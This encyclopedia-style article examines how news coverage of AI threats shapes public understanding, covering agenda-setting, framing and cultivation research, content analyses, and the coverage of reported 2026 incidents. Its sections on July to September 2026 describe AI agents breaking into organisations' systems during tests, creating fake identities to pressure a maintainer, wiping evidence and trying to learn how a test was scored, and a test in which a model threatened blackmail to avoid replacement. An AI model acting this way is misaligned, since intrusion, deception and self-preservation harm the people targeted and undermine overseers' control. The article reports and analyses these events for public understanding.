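# News Coverage of AI Threats and Its Effect on Public Outreach and Education

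## How news coverage can shape what people think about AI risk

News coverage of AI threats is journalism about how artificial intelligence (AI) could harm people on a large scale. It includes reports of AI systems that ignored instructions during tests, interviews with researchers who fear human extinction, and columns by writers who think the fear is overblown. Communication researchers studied the effects of news long before AI became a common subject, mostly by looking at coverage of elections, crime and the environment. Their theories are now relevant to teachers, campaigners and officials who try to explain AI risk to the public, because many listeners will have first heard about it in the news.

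Repeated news stories that AI may kill everyone can both help and hinder public education about the risk. Someone who has heard the claim twenty times may go to a library talk because of it, but may also arrive picturing an angry robot, which the speaker has to correct before explaining anything else. Others may be so sick of the same stories that they stay at home. The speaker never meets them, and so can't tell from the audience whether the coverage has helped overall.

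### Four terms

An AI-threat narrative is a story, factual or fictional, in which AI endangers people on a large scale. Examples include a film about a defence computer that starts a nuclear war and a front-page report of a scientist's warning that AI could cause human extinction.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humans permanently losing control over the future. AI systems holding power permanently would count even if everyone survived, but a chatbot giving thousands of people bad medical advice would not, however serious the harm.

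Rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, such as a coding program that deletes a company's backups after its operators told it to leave them alone. Journalists also call such events "rogue AI", which can hide the part that people played in them. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, cites a warning from the scholars Johnson and Verdicchio that people who debate AI risk can mistake a machine's autonomy for that of the humans whose choices drive the harm.

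Anthropomorphic language is wording that gives an AI system human traits, such as wanting, thinking, escaping or confessing. For example, "the chatbot panicked and then confessed" uses such language, while "the chatbot produced a false statement and later a correction" describes the same output without it. The habit is much older than current AI. In the 1960s, a chatbot called ELIZA impressed users by imitating talk therapy with simple rules. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, used the name "ELIZA effect" for people's readiness to credit even a basic program with a mind.

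### Four ways in which news can affect an audience

News can change what people think about, whether or not it changes their opinions. The founding study of this effect, called agenda-setting, is McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). In the autumn of 1968, they asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet committed to a presidential candidate, to name the key issues regardless of what politicians were saying. They also coded the political news in the nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that served the town. The emphasis the media gave the main issues in their major stories correlated with the voters' emphasis at .967, where 1 would be a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw wrote that this did not prove cause. They compared voters as a group with the media as a group, so the correlation cannot show that a voter who read more about crime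 cared more about it. Stronger causal evidence came much later from *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King and colleagues, 2017), for which the researchers recruited 48 mostly small American outlets to publish articles on agreed subjects on randomly chosen dates. Over the following week, Twitter discussion in each policy area grew by about 63% of a normal day's volume. That measures how many people spoke up, which is not quite the same as how they rank issues.

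Framing concerns how people judge an issue once they are thinking about it. Entman's *Framing* (1993) gives the definition that later researchers often start from. To frame is to select some aspects of reality and make them more prominent in a text, so as to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. For example, two reporters might cover a test in which an AI system copied itself to another server. If one writes about a disobedient machine and the other about a company that skipped a safeguard, their readers will probably look for different culprits and different remedies. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When told that one programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% chose the identical programme when told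 that 400 would die. News readers are less easily swayed than this suggests, because they bring their own mental categories to a text, and Entman warned that a frame researchers find in a text may have no influence on its audience. Those categories can also make it harder to teach people about AI. Anthis and colleagues note that it is difficult to promote a nuanced position on AI when people default to frames they already hold.

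Cultivation theory describes a slower effect. George Gerbner and Larry Gross set it out in *Living with Television* (1976) and restated it with three colleagues in a chapter of Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002). They argued that years of exposure to the same patterns across all of television, drama as well as news, lead viewers to see the real world as more like the one on television. In their samples of American programmes, at least half of the characters took part in violence in any given week, while official statistics show that under 1% of real Americans are victims of violent crime each year. Heavy viewers were more likely than comparable light viewers to think that most people cannot be trusted, a pattern the researchers called the "mean world" syndrome. If the theory carries over to AI, decades of films about murderous computers shape people's views of it as much as recent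 news does.

Studies of television's influence on its viewers have found small effects. *Television, Continuity, and Change* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2021) pooled 406 independent samples and found an average effect of .107, on a scale where 0 means no relationship. Gerbner's group replied to critics of such figures that a shift of a few percentage points can decide an election. But most of this work compares heavy with light viewers, and people who already find the world frightening may simply watch more television. Older results also need some care when applied to 2026. *Is time of the essence?* (2026), an analysis of seven leading theories of media effects, found that effect sizes had declined over time, and attributed the decline partly to changes in research methods and partly to changes in technology.

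None of these theories specifies what effect another story has on people who have already seen many like it. Repetition may have effects of its own, some of which may work against each other. People tend to judge a statement truer because they have seen it before (the illusory truth effect), which would help false claims as much as accurate warnings. They may also tire of a kind of message and avoid it (message fatigue), or lose trust in warnings when earlier ones did not come true (the false-alarm effect). Research on repeated persuasion goes back at least to a 1979 study by the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty. *The Effects of Repetitive News Framing on Political Opinions over Time* (Lecheler, Keer and colleagues, 2015) cites it among the evidence that people agree more with a message they have seen several times, especially when the repeats are well spaced.

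### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

People who argue about whether threat coverage "works" often have different results in mind. One is belief that the risk is real. Another is correct understanding of the risk, which does not require belief, since a sceptic may be able to state the argument for existential risk accurately and still reject it. A third is concern, meaning how worried about the risk people say they are in surveys. A fourth is salience, meaning how high they rank the risk among all the issues they care about. Someone can be very worried about AI when asked and never raise the subject unprompted. (Entman uses "salience" to mean how noticeable a detail in a text is.) The last is action or preparation, such as writing to a legislator, changing a school's curriculum or drawing up an emergency plan.

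Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*. They found that researchers often use overlapping terms, such as perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust, interchangeably, although the terms refer to different things.

To see why the distinctions matter, suppose a local newspaper runs stories for a month about a rogue AI that "hated its makers". A pollster questions the same 100 residents before and after the series.

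| Outcome | What the pollster counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Think AI could cause a global catastrophe | 40 | 60 |
| Understanding | Give a roughly accurate account of how | 20 | 12 |
| Concern | Describe themselves as very worried | 25 | 45 |
| Salience | Name AI among their three most important issues | 3 | 4 |
| Action | Did anything about it in the past month | 1 | 1 |

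Eight people who used to talk about a system pursuing a badly chosen goal now talk about a machine with a grudge. Salience has hardly changed because the town's largest employer closed in the same month. A campaigner who wanted the town to take AI seriously could use the increase in worry in the first row to call the series a success, while a science teacher could use the drop in accuracy in the second to call it a failure, and both would be citing correct figures. More of the town is now worried enough to attend the speaker's talk at the library, but fewer of those who come will start from an accurate idea of the risk.

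In a 1997 study that Gerbner and colleagues describe, heavy television viewers were more fearful than light viewers about specific environmental problems, but knew less about the environment and were less likely to be active on environmental issues. During the Gulf War of 1991, heavy viewers knew more military vocabulary and supported the war more strongly, but were less informed about the Middle East. These are correlations, so television may not have caused either pattern, but they do show that fearing a subject or knowing its vocabulary is a poor indicator of understanding it.

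### What the evidence can show

Most of the evidence on AI coverage comes from three kinds of study. One is the survey experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce comes from the text. This is the best way to find out whether, for example, anthropomorphic wording changes a reader's judgement. The usual weakness is that people read only one article, more attentively than they normally would, and answer a few minutes later.

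Pollsters who ask the public the same question every month can show whether concern rose or fell across a whole country, which no experiment can. They have much more trouble showing why, because a surge of news about dangerous AI tends to coincide with the events it covers, and perhaps with layoffs or a new product that frightened people by itself. If each poll surveys different people, an unchanged average may also hide one group that became more worried and another that stopped paying attention.

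In a content analysis, researchers code texts to establish what journalists published and how they worded it. Anthis and colleagues, for example, analyzed 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million social media posts. But even at that scale, researchers can't tell from a count of articles who read them or how readers interpreted them. Entman also complained that coders often just add up positive and negative statements without asking which ones a reader would notice.

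In the review by Biały and colleagues, nearly 60% of the studies relied on surveys, 12.4% used survey experiments and 3.2% analysed news media. Much of what researchers know about public opinion on AI therefore comes from surveys that record people's answers but don't directly test what led to them.

The effect of repeated messages is harder to study than the effect of a single one. Researchers have to bring the same people back over weeks, persuade them to keep reading, and compare them with people who saw the message only once. For AI, that comparison group barely exists because almost everyone has already heard that the technology might be dangerous and will hear it again between sessions.

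Lecheler and colleagues came close to the right design. They called the evidence on how repetition changes the strength and duration of framing effects "very limited", and divided 296 people in the Netherlands into four groups to test it. Two groups read four articles over two weeks, all slanted either for or against more spending on care for the elderly. The other two groups read a single article. Repetition had a stronger effect on opinion, and the effect was also more persistent when the researchers checked again four weeks after the last article. This persistence was clearest among people with moderate political knowledge. The researchers think these people pay enough attention to absorb a message but don't know enough to resist it.

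By contrast, an earlier and larger experiment by Lecheler and a colleague, *What a difference a day makes?* (2013), found that repeated frames did not systematically strengthen the effect on opinion among its 1,324 participants, though they could when the gap between two exposures was short. That exception is hard to reconcile with the persuasion research favouring longer gaps. The later study deserves some weight because it included more repeats and a longer follow-up, but its groups were small, with 63 to 87 people each. It also showed participants at most four articles, on a subject where nobody was predicting human extinction.

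## What the news says about dangerous AI

Stories about creations that turn on their makers are much older than computers. An essayist in The Conversation (2026), a website where academics write for general readers, traces them from Prometheus and *Frankenstein* to the films *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*. In 1977 the scholar Langdon Winner gave the name "autonomous technology" to the underlying idea that machines have taken on a life of their own and act on society with a purpose, often a destructive one. Journalists can use this plot without explaining it. For example, a columnist asked in The Irish Times' *AI is the latest obsession of the doomsday merchants* (May 2023) whether people would share the fate of the spaceship crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL takes over with fatal results. The columnist didn't think so, but the comparison still left readers thinking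 of HAL.

Picture editors use the same imagery. The essayist in The Conversation complains about pictures of artificial brains and an "omnipresent humanoid robot", which look nothing like the software in the story. It is unclear how often such pictures appear, because the large content studies of AI news described below analysed only text.

### From famous scientists to blackmail tests

The idea that AI could threaten humanity reached the news in 2014 through famous people. The entrepreneur Elon Musk compared developing artificial intelligence to summoning a demon, and less than six weeks later, in December, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In January 2015, both signed an open letter that called for research into keeping AI beneficial.

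In 2023 the warnings came from people closer to the technology. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published a letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

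These warnings were all about things that had not happened. In 2025 reporters got something closer to an event, when Anthropic disclosed a test of its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had placed the model in an invented company and given it emails showing that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair. In many runs the model threatened to expose the affair. The result sounds like an attempted crime unless readers know that no real engineer was involved and that Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement.

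Anthis and colleagues summarise a study by Fast and Horvitz of 30 years of AI coverage in *The New York Times*, which found growing concern about losing control of AI, but also hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare. British headlines from early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, were gloomier. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* reports that researchers found these headlines were often sensationalised and tended to stress "impending dangers", with only 13% about helpful or other positive uses. The other 87% were not all about danger, since a headline can also be neutral.

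### How much AI news is about catastrophe

Nick Diakopoulos, a professor of communication studies, described the result to Freethink as "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI". But the count he made with two colleagues suggests that most reporting on AI risk has little to do with Hollywood.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines English-language online news from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers searched for 40 keywords, removed sites that only aggregate news or distribute press releases, and managed to download 31,252 articles from 115 outlets. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to identify the articles that described some effect of AI and summarise the harmful effects in each. This produced 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles, so about six in ten articles reported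 no harm. The model then sorted the harms into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 existing lists of AI risks. On 300 harms that the researchers had sorted by hand, it scored 0.90 on a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy.

The table gives the four categories for which they published a figure for every country. One article can count in several rows.

| Share of articles that report the risk (%) | US | UK | Australia | India | Israel | South Africa |
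|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.3 | 36.8 | 34.5 | 28.9 | 25.1 | 44.6 |
| Malicious use, such as cyberattacks and disinformation | 31.1 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 21.2 | 20.5 | 15.5 | 25.9 | 24.2 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 18.9 |

Stories about AI escaping control mostly belong in a fifth category, which covers safety, failures and limitations. This category peaked at 21.4% of articles in Israel and 20.0% in the United States. But it also includes ordinary faults, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break, so stories about catastrophe must have made up a smaller share. At least until late 2024, a regular reader of free news sites would have seen many more stories about lost jobs and deepfakes than about extinction.

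The AI dangers covered by American news outlets also varied with the outlets' politics. Allaham and colleagues compared outlets across the political spectrum, using bias ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Malicious use appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 36.2% of those from left-wing outlets. Right-wing outlets worried about governments using AI to push a leftist agenda, while left-wing outlets worried about AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories. Right-wing outlets also paid less attention to socioeconomic and environmental harm (25.7%, compared with 35.1% to 40.2% elsewhere) and more to discrimination, often meaning bias against conservatives.

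In the safety category, left-wing outlets tended to report that AI systems were unreliable, while right-wing outlets wrote about systems powerful enough to "annihilate humankind" or take control of civilisation. This is a little surprising, given how often critics on the right now dismiss the subject as hysteria. But only 5.8% of the 7,893 American articles, or roughly 460, came from right-wing outlets, and the researchers gave examples of the contrast without measuring how common it was.

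A larger weakness of the sample is that the researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles on their filtered list, because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls or sign-up pages. Newspapers that charge readers are therefore underrepresented, and they may well have covered the extinction debate differently.

Anthis and colleagues used a computer to find clusters of words that appear in similar contexts in newspaper articles and tweets from 2018 to 2024. This method is better suited to showing how writers talk about AI than how often they mention a given risk. One newspaper cluster was built around "dystopian" and "science fiction", and in another, "doomsday" was close to "autonomous weapons". On Twitter, "take over", "destroy" and "wipe out" clustered with "utopia" and "singularity" (a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence advances beyond human understanding).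 The long list of clusters also covered robot vacuum cleaners, joint replacements and banking. Newspapers focused relatively more on components such as smart home devices, and Twitter on issues such as European law.

The researchers nevertheless say that perhaps one of the most common frames presents AI as an advanced, humanlike technology from science fiction. Their interviews with people who work in AI partly support this, since people in the industry seem to draw on films much as columnists do. One participant explained his hopes for the technology by contrasting Captain Kirk, who gives orders to his computer in *Star Trek*, with the humans in *WALL-E*, whom he saw as slaves to theirs.

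### Do journalists describe AI as a person?

EPIC, an American privacy organisation, writes that there are "countless examples" of major headlines that humanise AI. Jeanine Aune, Jo Mackiewicz and colleagues at Iowa State University tested how common such language is by searching a large collection of news writing from around the world for mental verbs, such as "learns", applied to AI. News From The States reported in January 2026 that, to the researchers' surprise, writers did not typically describe AI in human terms. In context, even a verb like "learns" did not always imply that AI was like a person. Similarly, "needs" in "the system needs more memory" describes a technical requirement rather than a feeling.

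EPIC could still be right that examples are easy to find. A collection of millions of articles can contain thousands of humanising headlines even if they are a tiny proportion of the total, and a few of them may reach far more people than the rest. Mental verbs are also only one way to make software sound human. A search for "thinks" and "knows" would miss "escape" and "go rogue", the two expressions that dominated coverage in the summer of 2026.

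### July and August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while the company was testing their cybersecurity skills. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps with little supervision. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three versions of its model Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during similar tests, after a configuration error gave the models internet access, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

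News reports differ on how many systems attacked Hugging Face. The Associated Press, as summarised by Geek News Central's *They're Building Skynet!! #1879* (2026), described one OpenAI system, and Nairametrics described two models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents had taken part. Much of the difference comes from what the writers counted, because a company can run hundreds of agents on one model. But a reader who pictures a single machine breaking out will struggle to understand why investigators spent so much time on how the agents communicated.

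The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, reported a third case, in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake online identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. The institute said this was the first time it had seen such clear risks from autonomy and deception in the real world "without specific prompting".

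By then journalists had settled on the phrase "going rogue". In a column on 7 August, *'Going rogue'* (2026), Kamal Ahmed, an editor at *Fortune*, asked whether it was time to stop talking about faulty models as if they were people. He observed that models are now also said to "escape", like prisoners, and to "hallucinate" rather than malfunction. His column made little difference to the vocabulary. At the end of September, a columnist in the *Los Angeles Times* still called "gone rogue" the most common description of what the systems had done, in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026).

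### September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger estimated the chance that AI would kill all humans at "&gt;10% within the next decade".

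*The Wall Street Journal* carried Coxon's warning the same day. The Argentine newspaper Ámbito reported in *El exinvestigador de Anthropic advirtió que la IA “podría llevarnos a la extinción”* that within about a day he had also appeared on NBC, CNN and Fox News, and his thread had passed 100 million views. The thread had more than 150 million views by Friday, when the Los Angeles Times published *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026). A view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen, so these figures are a poor measure of how many people read the thread.

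More insiders spoke up over the following days. Joe Benton, who had worked on an Anthropic safety team, resigned on 11 September. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI capabilities were advancing faster than safety work. He warned that, without a slowdown, AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet within six to twelve months. According to Geek News Central's summary, he proposed giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, letting rival companies agree on safety standards without breaking competition law, and seeking an understanding with authoritarian governments, including China's. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with him within days. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction but thought the details needed work.

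The story led the evening news on ABC and NBC on Monday 14 September. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (2026), Jorge Bonilla, writing for the conservative media watchdog NewsBusters, accused both networks of echoing hysteria but still called it the consensus top story. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reviewed the foreign press in *«Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества»* and found that commentators did not question whether there was a problem, although some suspected business leaders of exaggerating it for their own benefit. A writer for the German magazine *Der Spiegel* admitted that six months earlier he would probably have dismissed the warnings as an attempt to get publicity through fear, but the attacks over the summer had changed his mind.

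Some outlets then began to cover the coverage itself. *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026), an episode of the American public radio programme *On the Media*, was about the "feverish debate". On 27 September *CBS Sunday Morning* broadcast *AI risks* (2026), a television report on "AI bots going rogue" in which three researchers discussed the dangers and Andrew Ng, a cofounder of Google's AI programme, discussed whether to take the warnings seriously. Two days later Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share offering warned of "existential risks to humanity". Coxon was still appearing on television on 5 October, when he was on the satirical news programme *The Daily Show*, according to RadarOnline's *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'* (2026).

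The Los Angeles Times columnist wrote that almost every news website and cable show had taken up the story, but this was an impression, and no content analysis comparable to those of 2022 to 2024 yet covers that month. Still, people who had been trying for years to get the subject into the news noticed a difference. Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun* quotes Nate Soares, who has long warned about extinction from AI, as saying that the message "never broke containment until now". Daniel Roher, an Oscar-winning filmmaker, released a documentary on AI risk in March that had less impact than he expected. In September his friends and relatives began calling to ask him about the risks.

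### Events, forecasts and motives

A headline about dangerous AI can report an event, a forecast, or a motive for what a system did, and each needs different evidence. An investigator can check whether agents entered a company's servers, but nobody can yet check whether AI will kill everyone by 2030. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, The Next Web, 2026) led with an event, the researcher's resignation. *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (CBS News, 2026) led with a forecast and added Coxon's comparison of AI development with *The Terminator*. The Czech article *Co když AI zjistí, že ji chceme vypnout?* (Aktuálně.cz) led with a motive.

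| Headline | Outlet | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| "An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives" | The Next Web (Stanciuc) | A resignation and the accusation that came with it |
| "Why So Many AI Researchers Think the Machines Could Kill Everyone" | *Wired* | A belief about the future, and a claim that it is widespread |
| AI could grow "smart enough to kill us" | CBS News | One researcher's forecast |
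| "What if AI finds out we want to switch it off?" (translated) | Aktuálně.cz | A motive for an imagined future system |

Science and Culture Today's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026) lists a *Wired* headline among its examples of panic. The headline concerns a belief held by Coxon, Hubinger and others that AI could lead to human extinction. A reporter can confirm that they believe this by asking them, but whether they are right is a separate question, and readers can easily mistake a report of the belief for a claim that it is true. Hindustan Times called the view that AI *will* lead to human extinction a fringe opinion among industry experts. This is compatible with the *Wired* headline, which is about what *could* happen. Someone who puts the risk at 10% thinks AI could cause extinction but does not think it will.

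News coverage also left out the conditions attached to forecasts. Coxon and Hubinger both described the risk from current models as minimal, and Coxon said he was worried about what would follow if AI began to improve itself, according to Ámbito. Amodei refused to give CNN's Anderson Cooper a probability because it would make the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice", when he thought it depended on what companies and governments did next. In its headline about the interview, the International Business Times reported that he feared a threat to humanity "this decade" but left out that condition. The Los Angeles Times quotes a broader criticism from Michael Vermeer, a security researcher at the RAND Corporation, who calls such predictions prophecies rather than forecasts and says they all involve assumptions that nobody can test.

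Reporters strayed furthest from the record when describing motives. The Greek site Reporter.gr, drawing on *The Wall Street Journal*, wrote in *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* that the summer's attacks had shown how AI systems can adopt malicious goals and try to hide them from humans. There is some support for the claim about hiding, since Ahmed reports that the agents in the British institute's case wiped evidence of what they had done. The claim about malicious goals has less support. METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic judged that, in the incidents it reviewed, its own models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly but had not tried to conceal anything.

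The Czech headline has a more complicated origin. In a thought experiment, Coxon had asked *Wired*'s readers to imagine a future AI that learns someone will switch it off tomorrow and wipes out humanity to survive. Aktuálně.cz correctly attributed this to him. Further down, the same article describes the July agents as failing to solve some of their security exercises and then looking for other ways to solve them, without mentioning any wish to survive. Readers who skim the article could easily combine the two and conclude that OpenAI's agents had acted to survive.

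Critics of this sort of language sometimes overcorrected. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who told the BBC that there was a lot of risk in describing AI this way, said of the Anthropic case that the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". The Los Angeles Times columnist insisted that the systems were still under their handlers' control. Anthropic's staff had told the models to attack targets they believed were simulated, and a human error had connected the models to the internet. But nobody at OpenAI had told its agents to attack Hugging Face, and the British institute stressed that it had not prompted the deception it found. A third description would fit the published findings better, that the agents took harmful steps nobody had authorised while working on tasks people had given them.

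## The case that threat coverage harms public understanding

In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026), the American technology journalist Karl Bode criticized the September coverage, writing that doomsday talk helps technology companies overstate what their software can do, makes it easier to pass laws that protect them, distances executives from their bad choices, and distracts the public from less fantastical problems. Critics often make these charges together, but the charges rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject another. Bode's list omits a complaint made mainly by people who think the danger is real, which is that constant warnings teach people to ignore a true one.

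### Blaming the machine

Critics worry that people will accept "the AI went rogue" as an explanation that leaves out any bad design or careless testing by the company. If a driver forgets the handbrake and a lorry rolls into a shop, a reporter can joke that it "made a run for it" because readers know that lorries don't make plans, but readers are less sure about AI systems. If people blame the company less for an AI system's failure, they will also put less pressure on it to change.

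Ahmed made this argument in his August column. He wrote that the phrase suits AI companies because, if the public believes that agents act autonomously, "human responsibility for what is being built dissipates". He quoted a post in which Anil Seth said that such language "makes the challenge of control much harder than it already is". Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, calls the wider problem "accountability laundering". A system's designer, the company that deploys it, the business that buys it and the person who uses it can each blame one of the others, and if the system seems to have a will of its own, they can all blame it too.

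A chatbot's humanlike output can mislead experienced journalists about whether a company has responded to a scandal. In January 2026, many news outlets reported that people were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of women and girls without their consent. James Ball's *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (2026) describes the coverage that followed. *Newsweek* reported that Grok had apologised, and CNBC that it was fixing "lapses" in its safeguards. But xAI had announced neither, and its press office had answered Reuters with "legacy media lies". Grok had generated the apology after a user asked it for a heartfelt one. Reuters included it in a story, which it later amended, and other outlets apparently adapted that story. The writer Parker Molloy, who collected the headlines, called this way of framing the news "a gift to tech companies".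 The episode doesn't show that readers blamed xAI any less.

Milton Mueller's Internet Governance Project, which studies internet policy, took a harder line in February 2026. It was responding to a *Wall Street Journal* article about an AI application that had "bullied" Scott Shambaugh, a Denver engineer, after he rejected code it had submitted to a software project. The group argued that signs of autonomy disappear once experimenters reveal exactly what they told the system to do. It said reporters should ask whether a person prompted the application to submit the code, whether the application or a person set up the blog that attacked Shambaugh, and whether anyone had told it to react angrily to a rejection. The group also thinks that safety researchers have an incentive to find alarming behaviour, because a finding that AI models are ordinary computing infrastructure would never make the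 front page. It wants them to study software liability instead, meaning who should pay when a particular product causes harm.

Some of the answers to these questions from the summer of 2026 went against the group's view. Nobody had prompted the deception that Britain's AI Security Institute reported, and the institute has no model to sell. But the argument about responsibility is consistent with AI systems acting in ways nobody intended. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite he never ordered, and a company can likewise be at fault for releasing or testing a system it could not control.

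Dramatic language does not always absolve companies of responsibility, either. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* compared the summer's incidents to a cockroach infestation and described agents "escaping their supposed human masters", yet its subheading includes the instruction to "regulate aggressively". One columnist's conclusion is weak evidence of how ordinary readers interpret such wording, which survey experiments could test.

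### Drawing attention away from present harms

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender put this argument in the title of a *Scientific American* essay, *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction* (Hanna and Bender). People, newspapers and parliaments have limited attention, so if stories about extinction take up more of it, less remains for people whom AI is already hurting. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker suggested why this might suit both journalists and the industry. She said that stories about distant disaster tempt outlets in search of clicks, and that most people in the technology industry don't need to worry that a sexist algorithm will refuse them a loan.

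Natasha Lennard, a columnist at The Intercept, restated the case six days after Coxon resigned. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), she called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms", by which she meant surveillance companies such as Palantir, AI in warfare and the spread of data centres. She says her argument holds whatever the executives believe. But she found the timing suspicious, because the heads of AI companies began calling for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

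Public opposition to data centres grew during three years in which AI's leaders repeatedly warned of extinction, so the warnings didn't prevent it. This can also count against Lennard's argument, though she could answer that the opposition would have grown faster without the warnings.

Other critics disagree about what the public should focus on instead. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow thinks AI is largely a labour issue. Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), an interview about his new book, explains his term "reverse centaur". A centaur is someone a machine assists, and a reverse centaur is someone who ends up serving the machine, such as an Uber driver whose working day an algorithm controls. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) focuses more on politics, arguing that the threat of apocalypse misdirects both regulation and the industry's opponents.

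In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, writes that "unrealistic melodrama sucks away attention" from cybercrime, misinformation and fake pornography (Marcus). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at almost any mental task.) He also suspects that the warnings made some present harms worse, because American officials who kept hearing that AI would soon change the world may have become keener to use unreliable systems in war. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) extends the point to health care, and adds that people who don't know the technology are more likely to accept its mistakes if they have heard that it is extremely capable. The charge that warnings worsen present harms is more serious than the charge of distraction, but it is harder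 to prove because generals and hospital managers hear about AI's abilities from salespeople as well as from people who fear it.

The most careful examination of the distraction argument found little to support it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the researchers first wrote the argument out in steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly has four effects:

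- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to concentrate on AI that doesn't exist yet.

A further premise is that these effects, if they occur, draw attention away from real harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it had happened, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. On the last effect, they pointed out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also questioned whether the total amount of attention is fixed, since a frightening possibility may interest people in AI's other dangers too. But they accepted that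 some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data, for instance, may do nothing to stop an AI takeover.

One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but readers can check the reasoning themselves. A bigger limitation is that much of the researchers' evidence concerns politicians and companies, and all of it predates the September 2026 coverage. The count by Allaham and colleagues, which covers news published up to late 2024, is consistent with their conclusion. Hoes and Gilardi have run experiments on the separate question of readers' priorities.

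### Fear as advertising

Companies don't usually advertise that their products could kill people. Tobacco firms denied this for decades, and Swoboda and colleagues note that executives in dangerous industries have typically played risks down. Critics who call AI warnings a form of marketing therefore need to explain why AI should be different. They argue that causing cancer doesn't make a cigarette a better product, whereas software that could take over the world must be extremely capable, and so should also be able to handle ordinary business tasks such as accounting.

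An essay in the American science magazine Undark called doomsaying "great marketing." Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* applied the idea to Sam Altman, who had written that the transition to superintelligence might be the most important, hopeful and scary project in history.

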